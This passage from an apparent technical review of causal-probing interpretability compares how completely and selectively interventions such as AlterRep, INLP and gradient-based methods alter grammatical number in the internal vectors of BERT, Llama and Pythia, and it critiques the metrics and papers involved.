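Dividing by m, the largest possible shift from P, again gives a scale from 0 to 1. Canby and colleagues average both scores over the test set and combine the averages C and S into reliability, their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an intervention is meant to remove grammatical number, but the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. The distance from an even split is 0.4, and k is 2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Meanwhile, the probability of one value of a second property has moved from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, which gives a selectivity of 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is then

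R = (2 × 0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 0.32

The ordinary average would be 0.475. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so an intervention that does almost nothing scores poorly. For example, if the vector is unchanged and the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, selectivity is perfect but reliability is only about 0.04.

### Results in BERT's last layer

Canby and colleagues applied the scores to the agreement task, using the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. The target property was the subject's number, and the second property was the number of a distractor just before the verb. They changed the [MASK] vector in BERT's last layer, so that no later layer could restore the property.

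Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on 40 percent of the sentences and the probes that guide the interventions on another 40 percent, then tested on the rest. The validation probes had hidden layers, in line with Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the most accurate probe. Canby and colleagues also chose the training data so that the subject's number and the distractor's number were independent. Otherwise, a validation probe for one could have relied on the other, the error that Kumar and colleagues describe.

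The comparison included AutoAttack, which combines several gradient-based and other attacks. Each method had a setting for its strength, and the table shows the scores at the setting with the highest reliability:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
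| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger interventions were generally more complete and less selective, the trade-off that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* had described in theory. The gradient-based methods reached full completeness at high strengths, but their reliability never exceeded 0.55. The removal methods, INLP and R-LACE, never achieved high completeness, even after deleting up to 40 directions. Canby and colleagues attribute their higher selectivity to being designed to change the vector as little as possible, which the gradient-based methods are not.

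Selectivity is the weaker of the two measurements because it covers only one property. An intervention that scrambled the verb's tense or meaning could still get a perfect selectivity score. Only about one in six test sentences has a distractor of this kind. The validation probe for the distractor's number was 88.4 percent accurate, while always answering "singular" would be right for 81.5 percent of the distractors in the test set. The validation probe for the subject's number is much more trustworthy, with an accuracy of 99.4 percent.

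The gradient-based methods raise a different concern about completeness because they follow the gradient of one probe with hidden layers and are tested with another of the same kind. A change that alters the first probe's prediction may also alter the second's without affecting what BERT uses. This is less worrying because linear validation probes gave these methods very similar scores. Khorasani and colleagues also applied these measures to left-to-right models, and their method, which follows the model's own output scores instead of a probe, achieved perfect or nearly perfect completeness.

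### Do reliable interventions change BERT's choice of verb?

Before any intervention, BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.6 percent of the test sentences. At most intervention strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. The gradient-based methods could do the same only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they were nearly complete but much less selective. INLP's effect grew with its reliability. R-LACE had a similar effect on accuracy whether its scores were higher or lower.

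The overall link between reliability and lost accuracy, which Canby and colleagues take as a sign that their scores are useful, follows partly from what the interventions are meant to do. A perfect reversal of number should lower BERT's accuracy from 98.6 percent to nearly zero. A perfect removal should lower it by only 29 points if BERT then always chose the singular (right in about 70 percent of the sentences), or by 49 if it guessed at random. Accuracy should therefore fall less after INLP, which removes number, than after AlterRep, which reverses it, even if both worked perfectly. The link within a single method is better evidence that the scores are useful, and it comes mostly from completeness.

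### Two versions with different conclusions

The 2024 version of Canby and colleagues' paper concluded that AlterRep, a linear method, had the best balance of completeness and selectivity. The December 2025 version concludes that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". The conclusions differ because the early version tested only the last layer and the revision added the others; the last-layer scores did not change. The gradient-based methods were more reliable in BERT's first nine layers, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. With linear validation probes, the methods ranked in much the same order in each layer, but AlterRep's lead in the upper layers was smaller.

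For BERT, "in most layers" would be more accurate than "almost always". Lasri and colleagues found that deleting number from [MASK] did by far the most damage in layers 10 to 12, so AlterRep is the more reliable method in the layers where BERT's choice of verb depends most on the vector being changed. The early version's advice is still sound for a researcher who wants to know how BERT uses number at [MASK].

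The pattern may arise because BERT encodes number more linearly near the output, as Canby and colleagues suggested for the last layer. However, the layer scores describe a vector just after the change, and Canby and colleagues left it to future work to measure whether later layers undo the change.

### Is concept removal really less complete?

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes in these experiments, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. Canby and colleagues say INLP may have scored poorly because there are no real examples of vectors without grammatical number, so their validation probes never saw any in training.

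That explanation weakens the result it is meant to support. If a validation probe makes confident predictions because an erased vector is unlike anything in its training data, low completeness shows that the probe is unreliable on such vectors, not that they still encode grammatical number.

A low completeness score can also result from either remaining information or confident mistakes. Suppose that, after a removal, the validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, and 0.1 for the rest. The probe's predictions then carry no information about number, but completeness is 0.2 for every vector, the same as if the probe gave 0.9 to the correct value every time. INLP's 0.33 means that the probe's top prediction had an average probability of about 0.83, but it doesn't show how often that prediction was correct.

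Canby and colleagues could reply that BERT, like the validation probe, is frozen and would also treat these vectors as singular or plural. That is a good reason to prefer vectors that are neutral for a frozen network. But if BERT misclassified half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones, its accuracy would fall to about 50 percent, and the experiment would correctly show that BERT uses number.

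The uniform target is also debatable. Canby and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on erased vectors would learn to predict each value's frequency, as in the definition of linear guardedness. They see no reason for a frozen probe to do so, and argue that a vector with no information about number should make neither value more likely. But there is equally little reason for a frozen probe to output 50–50 on vectors it never saw in training. Even a linear probe has a constant term b, which can favour the more common value when the vector provides no evidence.

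The choice of target affects the completeness score. About 69.8 percent of the test subjects are singular. If a validation probe assigned every erased vector a 69.8 percent probability of being singular, its output would contain no information about number, yet completeness would be only 0.60. Combined with INLP's selectivity of 0.78, that would give a reliability of 0.68, higher than any gradient-based method achieved. INLP's actual completeness was well below 0.60, so the target alone cannot explain its low score, but it could still change the ranking of the methods.

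High completeness is also harder to achieve for removal. The score for a counterfactual intervention cannot fall when the probe becomes more certain of the new value, so AlterRep can overshoot without losing completeness. INLP gets the highest score only if the probe is evenly split between singular and plural. AlterRep's best strength was α = 0.1, which made the validation probe almost certain of the opposite number. If the directions had length 1, as in the original method, each component AlterRep put back was a tenth of its original size. Anything INLP had left behind must have been weaker than that. The probe's confidence after INLP may therefore reflect small traces of number, or no information about number at all.

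These results show only that INLP and R-LACE did not make the vectors neutral for a frozen validation probe, which is narrower than the early version's claim that removal may not be an effective approach. Training new probes on the erased vectors, and reporting how often the original probes were still right, would show how much number information remained. The comparison also left out LEACE and mean projection, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be more targeted than INLP.

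### The reply to Kumar and colleagues

Canby and colleagues also used their results to answer the earlier criticism of causal probing. They make two points:

1. The critics tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, while causal probing asks whether an existing model already uses it.
2. The critics studied only linear removal, so their findings may not apply to counterfactual or nonlinear interventions.

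The first point does not apply to the main experiments of Kumar and colleagues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa beforehand, but they kept the classifier frozen while INLP ran, as in causal probing, and reported the results with retraining separately. The remaining objection is that these models had learned a specific task, while BERT was predicting words without further training.

The second point is stronger, although the critics had also studied gradient reversal. AlterRep reversed BERT's choice of verb with moderately high selectivity, which random damage would be unlikely to do. But AlterRep takes its directions from INLP's probes, so tilted directions would affect it too. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based method will have similar problems, and the low selectivity of the gradient-based methods is consistent with that.

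INLP's selectivity of 0.78 suggests that it did limited harm to the distractor's number, but this is a mild test of Kumar and colleagues' criticism. In the test sentences with a distractor, the distractor is plural after about 14 percent of singular subjects and 29 percent of plural ones. Kumar and colleagues found the worst damage when the two properties were much more closely linked. A direct test of their claim would repeat the BERT experiment with stronger correlations in the data used to train the intervention's probes, while keeping the validation data balanced.

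## Why BERT came first, and what carries over to left-to-right models

Canby and colleagues compared the interventions in 2024, when much larger left-to-right models were already in wide use. They chose BERT because researchers had studied it closely and because other groups had designed many of the methods with masked models in mind. Davies and colleagues add that a single vector at the last layer determines BERT's prediction, and that the model is small but still capable of the tasks. Fill-in-the-blank tests also suit a model that takes in context from both sides. BERT was therefore a sensible place to start, but many of these reasons apply equally to some left-to-right models.

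### What the earlier literature provided

*A Primer in BERTology*, by Anna Rogers, Olga Kovaleva and Anna Rumshisky, surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. It gave later researchers a catalogue of what probes could find in the model's vectors, along with test results that were hard to reconcile with those findings. For example, probes could recover much of a sentence's parse tree, but in Allyson Ettinger's tests BERT's predictions stayed the same when the words were out of order or the subject and object were missing. Probes also identified names accurately, but replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85 percent of BERT's predictions.

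Rogers and colleagues suggest that the results on syntax arise either because BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or because BERT does not need syntax for its tasks. They favour the second explanation because extra training on parsing had made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. Causal probing could test this directly, so earlier work on BERT gave researchers questions to investigate as well as background knowledge.

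Researchers began with BERT because it had set records on many language benchmarks. They stayed with it partly because, once findings had accumulated, a new result on BERT was easier to interpret than the same result on an unfamiliar model. For instance, AlterRep's advantage in the upper layers matters more in light of what Lasri and colleagues had already found there. But a method tested mainly on one model may depend on that model's peculiarities.

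### The last layer and the masked position

After BERT's last layer, only the vector at [MASK] affects the prediction for the missing word. Davies and colleagues therefore argue that any property BERT still uses at that point must be in this vector. If an intervention removes the property there, BERT cannot recover it from the other words.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the last layer. When a property is removed at an earlier layer, attention can bring it back from other words, which is one reason it can still be recovered.

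Nor is the argument specific to masked models. Khorasani and colleagues write the scores that a left-to-right model gives to all possible next words as

φ = W h + b

Here h is the last-layer vector at the final position, W has one row of weights per vocabulary item, and b is a list of constants. If the text so far is "The boy with the keys", the model computes the scores for the verb using only the vector at "keys". If grammatical number is removed from that vector, the model cannot restore it from any other word.

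Altering vectors at earlier layers is in one respect simpler in left-to-right models. A change at the final position cannot affect the vectors of earlier words, because those vectors don't depend on later positions. In BERT, a change at [MASK] can spread to every other word in the next layer and return to [MASK] in the one after that.

### Gaps with words on both sides

BERT can use the words on both sides of a mask, so it allows prompts that a left-to-right model could not use unchanged. In "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", BERT can use the whole description, while a left-to-right model would have only "A laser is a". Tucker and colleagues relied on this in "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", where the word after the mask limits what can fill it.

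But words after the gap can also provide shortcuts. Davies and colleagues note that a model might complete the laser prompt with a word that often occurs near "light", without using the "is a" relation. They contrast it with prompts such as "A cat is a type of [MASK]", which provide little besides the relation. The gap comes last in the cat prompt, so a left-to-right model can complete it too. Agreement tasks have a similar problem, since a word after the verb can reveal the verb's number. Cutting the sentence off before the verb removes that clue, and the task remains possible because English subjects usually come before the verb.

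One-word answers make scoring easy in both kinds of model, because the researcher can compare the probabilities of two vocabulary items. But Canby and colleagues had to leave out sentences whose verb did not have both forms in BERT's vocabulary, and Davies and colleagues limited the possible answers to words that were correct for at least one prompt in the same task. This limit made BERT less likely to lose credit for a reasonable answer such as "mammal" where the dataset expected "animal".

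### Size and cost

BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and Davies and colleagues used it without further training. Running the model on all the prompts, training probes for 14 tasks and carrying out every intervention took less than an hour on a single GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card. Doing this ten times for both BERT and RoBERTa took less than 20 hours, so they could check how much the results depended on the probes' random starting points.

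Rogers and colleagues described the size of models like BERT as an obstacle because it made them hard to retrain and test in variant forms. Size is less of an obstacle for causal probing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only small probes. BERT needs less compute than a model with billions of parameters, which is a good reason to prefer it to such a model, but not a reason to prefer masked models in general. Among left-to-right models, the original GPT was about as large as BERT-base, and Pythia-70M is smaller.

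### Earlier interventions on other models

Researchers designed some of the experiments for masked models, but little of the mathematics. INLP began as a way to hide gender from classifiers, and its projection works on any vector. CALM depends more on the masked format because its probes also take the vector of a word put in the gap, and BERT computes that vector from the words on both sides.

Probe-guided interventions also predate BERT's release. Giulianelli and colleagues published their LSTM experiment in August 2018. They intervened just after the subject because their probes had shown that, in sentences the LSTM later got wrong, number was already harder to read at the subject, before any distractor had appeared.

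They had also trained a separate probe for each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, but probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked at one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM stores grammatical number in at least two ways, one tied to the subject and one that lasts until the verb. Four years later, Lasri and colleagues found a similar difference in BERT, which encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

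Researchers soon intervened on left-to-right transformers too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues examined gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2. They treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators, meaning parts through which a change in the input affects the output. To test a mediator, a researcher can swap its activity between runs on two inputs, as in an interchange intervention. This needs no probe, so it is not causal probing in the narrow sense. Researchers developed most of the probe-guided methods on BERT, although it was neither the first language model they intervened on nor the only transformer available to them.

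### When the output becomes part of the input

A left-to-right model writes a text one word at a time, adding each word to the input before it predicts the next. This does not affect a test that needs only one verb, but in a longer text, changing one word can affect everything that follows, even if the researcher alters no other vector.

This makes some results ambiguous. Khorasani and colleagues steered a model to write "her" instead of "his" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model began its next sentence with "She", which they take as a sign that the intervention had changed the gender encoded in the model's vectors. But "her" was now part of the text and could have led to "She" by itself. Putting "her" into the text by hand, without altering any vector, would show whether the intervention had a further effect.

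The loop also runs in only one direction, so words already written cannot adapt to a later change. Khorasani and colleagues tried to solve this with a lookahead method that adjusts the vectors at positions before the word to be edited. Choosing a single next word stops the gradient from passing back to those vectors, so they replace the chosen word with an average of all word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. The model was not trained on such averages, so feeding them in quickly ruins the text it writes. They therefore write the text with averages that are almost identical to a single word's vector, and use broader averages only to compute the gradient.

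In one example, Khorasani and colleagues asked for "were" in place of "was" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", and the model wrote "Today, we were upset and left the room". The result is grammatical, but the intervention changed the subject to suit the verb, while an agreement test checks whether the model matches the verb to the subject. The method can also fail when the subject and verb are far apart, as in the sentence about the bag, where "boy" did not change. They give only examples of edited texts and no overall success rate.

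Probe labels also have to be chosen carefully for left-to-right models. In "The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country", "welcomed" is inside a relative clause. BERT's vector for "welcomed" can draw on the whole sentence, but a left-to-right model processes the word before "by", when it could still be the main verb, so that model's vector cannot reliably encode the clause boundary.

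### BERT's methods in Llama and Pythia

CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts published in 2024, provides matched pairs of prompts, grouped by grammatical phenomenon. One pair is "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", which call for "he" and "she". Khorasani and colleagues used these pairs, as well as the Wikipedia agreement sentences, to test AlterRep and the gradient-based methods on the last layer of two left-to-right models. The table compares the Wikipedia results with those of Canby and colleagues for BERT. Each cell gives completeness, selectivity and reliability:

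| Method | BERT-base | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.89 / 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.73 / 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Model's own output scores | not tested | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |

Of the methods tested on BERT, AlterRep was again the most reliable in Llama. In Pythia-70M it was the least reliable because its selectivity was very low. This may be because Khorasani and colleagues used 32 directions in both models, which is less than 1 percent of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's vectors but about 6 percent of the 512 in Pythia-70M's.

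The low scores for FGSM and PGD are less informative. Canby and colleagues tried 29 strengths on BERT and found that 0.112 was the most reliable for both methods, while Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. The right strength depends on the scale of a model's vectors, so a finer search might have improved the results. The selectivity scores are not strictly comparable with BERT's, because Khorasani and colleagues counted the absence of a distractor as one of the second property's values.

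Many of the selectivity scores on CausalGym carry little information. The second property is the kind of preposition near the end of the prompt. If no prompt in a suite contains a preposition, the validation probe has only one label to learn and will probably predict it whatever the intervention does. This would explain why all four methods scored a perfect 1.00 for selectivity on the gender suite in both models.

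Some completeness scores are also suspicious. AlterRep's completeness in Pythia-70M was exactly 0.50 on several suites. Each pair of prompts provides one change in each direction, so a validation probe that gave every altered vector the same label would produce this score. AlterRep may have moved the vectors so far that the probe could no longer tell the two targets apart.

All these scores measure the altered vectors, not the models' word predictions. They show that AlterRep can make a probe predict the opposite grammatical number from Llama's vectors, but not that it makes Llama predict the wrong verb, as it did with BERT.

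### Readable properties that have no effect

BERT encodes some properties in layers where changing them has no effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a similar gap between encoding and use during training, using six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight steps from 1,000 to 143,000. At every size and step, a linear probe could read the answer to a simple task from the model's vectors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last of these steps.

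Xun then added the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length 1, to the vector a at the place where the probe had read it:

a ← a + λŵ

The effect e is the average change in the score of the correct answer. Xun compared it with the effects of random directions of the same length, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (e − μ) / σ

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no clear effect. Four of the other five effects were negative, and those four all occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. By chance, about two of the 48 results would fall outside the range from −2 to 2. A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models, which are also left-to-right, showed the same pattern more weakly.

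Xun concludes that a probe can be useful for monitoring a model long before its direction can steer the model, if it ever can. The experiment supports this for the directions tested, but it does not show that the models ignored the property, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one to change, as in Jin and colleagues' example. Adding the difference between the class averages would have been a fairer test.

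The size of the change matters too. By the end of training, the largest model's vectors typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so a step of length 1 would not usually have reversed its sign. The BERT interventions that changed the verb did reverse the sign, and often made the component several times larger. Xun reports that stronger steps had no effect either. But the measurements in the two largest models were noisy. A typical random effect in those models was about 0.03, while the largest effect of the probe's direction in any model was 0.016.

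Xun's tasks contrast answer formats instead of testing grammar, so the early readability may also simply reflect wording that distinguishes the prompts, much as a probe can separate "boy" from "boys" using BERT's initial word vectors. Testing the probes on untrained models would show how much of their accuracy came from the models' training.

### Which findings have been reproduced

Several BERT findings have counterparts in left-to-right models, although the methods often differ:

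| Finding in BERT | Evidence from left-to-right models |
|---|---|
| Word prediction uses part of speech | Belrose and colleagues: removing it from every layer greatly increased LLaMA's prediction loss |
| Nouns and verbs encode number differently | Solinsky and Pakhomov: separate features in Pythia-70M |
| Number reaches the verb partly through other words | Li and colleagues: the same in a French model |
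| Changing the encoded number of the subject changes the verb | Yao and colleagues: swapping the activity of a few components had most of this effect in Pythia-1B |
| AlterRep is the most reliable probe-guided method at the last layer | Khorasani and colleagues: true of Llama-3-8B but not of Pythia-70M |

The evidence for grammatical number is the strongest because it comes from several methods and more than one language. The part-of-speech result is also a close match, since Belrose and colleagues used LEACE on both BERT and left-to-right models.

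None of these studies repeats the AlterRep experiment on relative clauses, though the gap experiments of Boguraev and colleagues come close. None replaces the parse tree of an ambiguous sentence either. Doing so in a left-to-right model would require a probe for unfinished sentences. The studies also don't test whether removing phrase boundaries or named entities affects next-word prediction.

Khorasani and colleagues report reliability only for the last layer. The ranking of methods in Llama could differ in lower layers, as it does in BERT.
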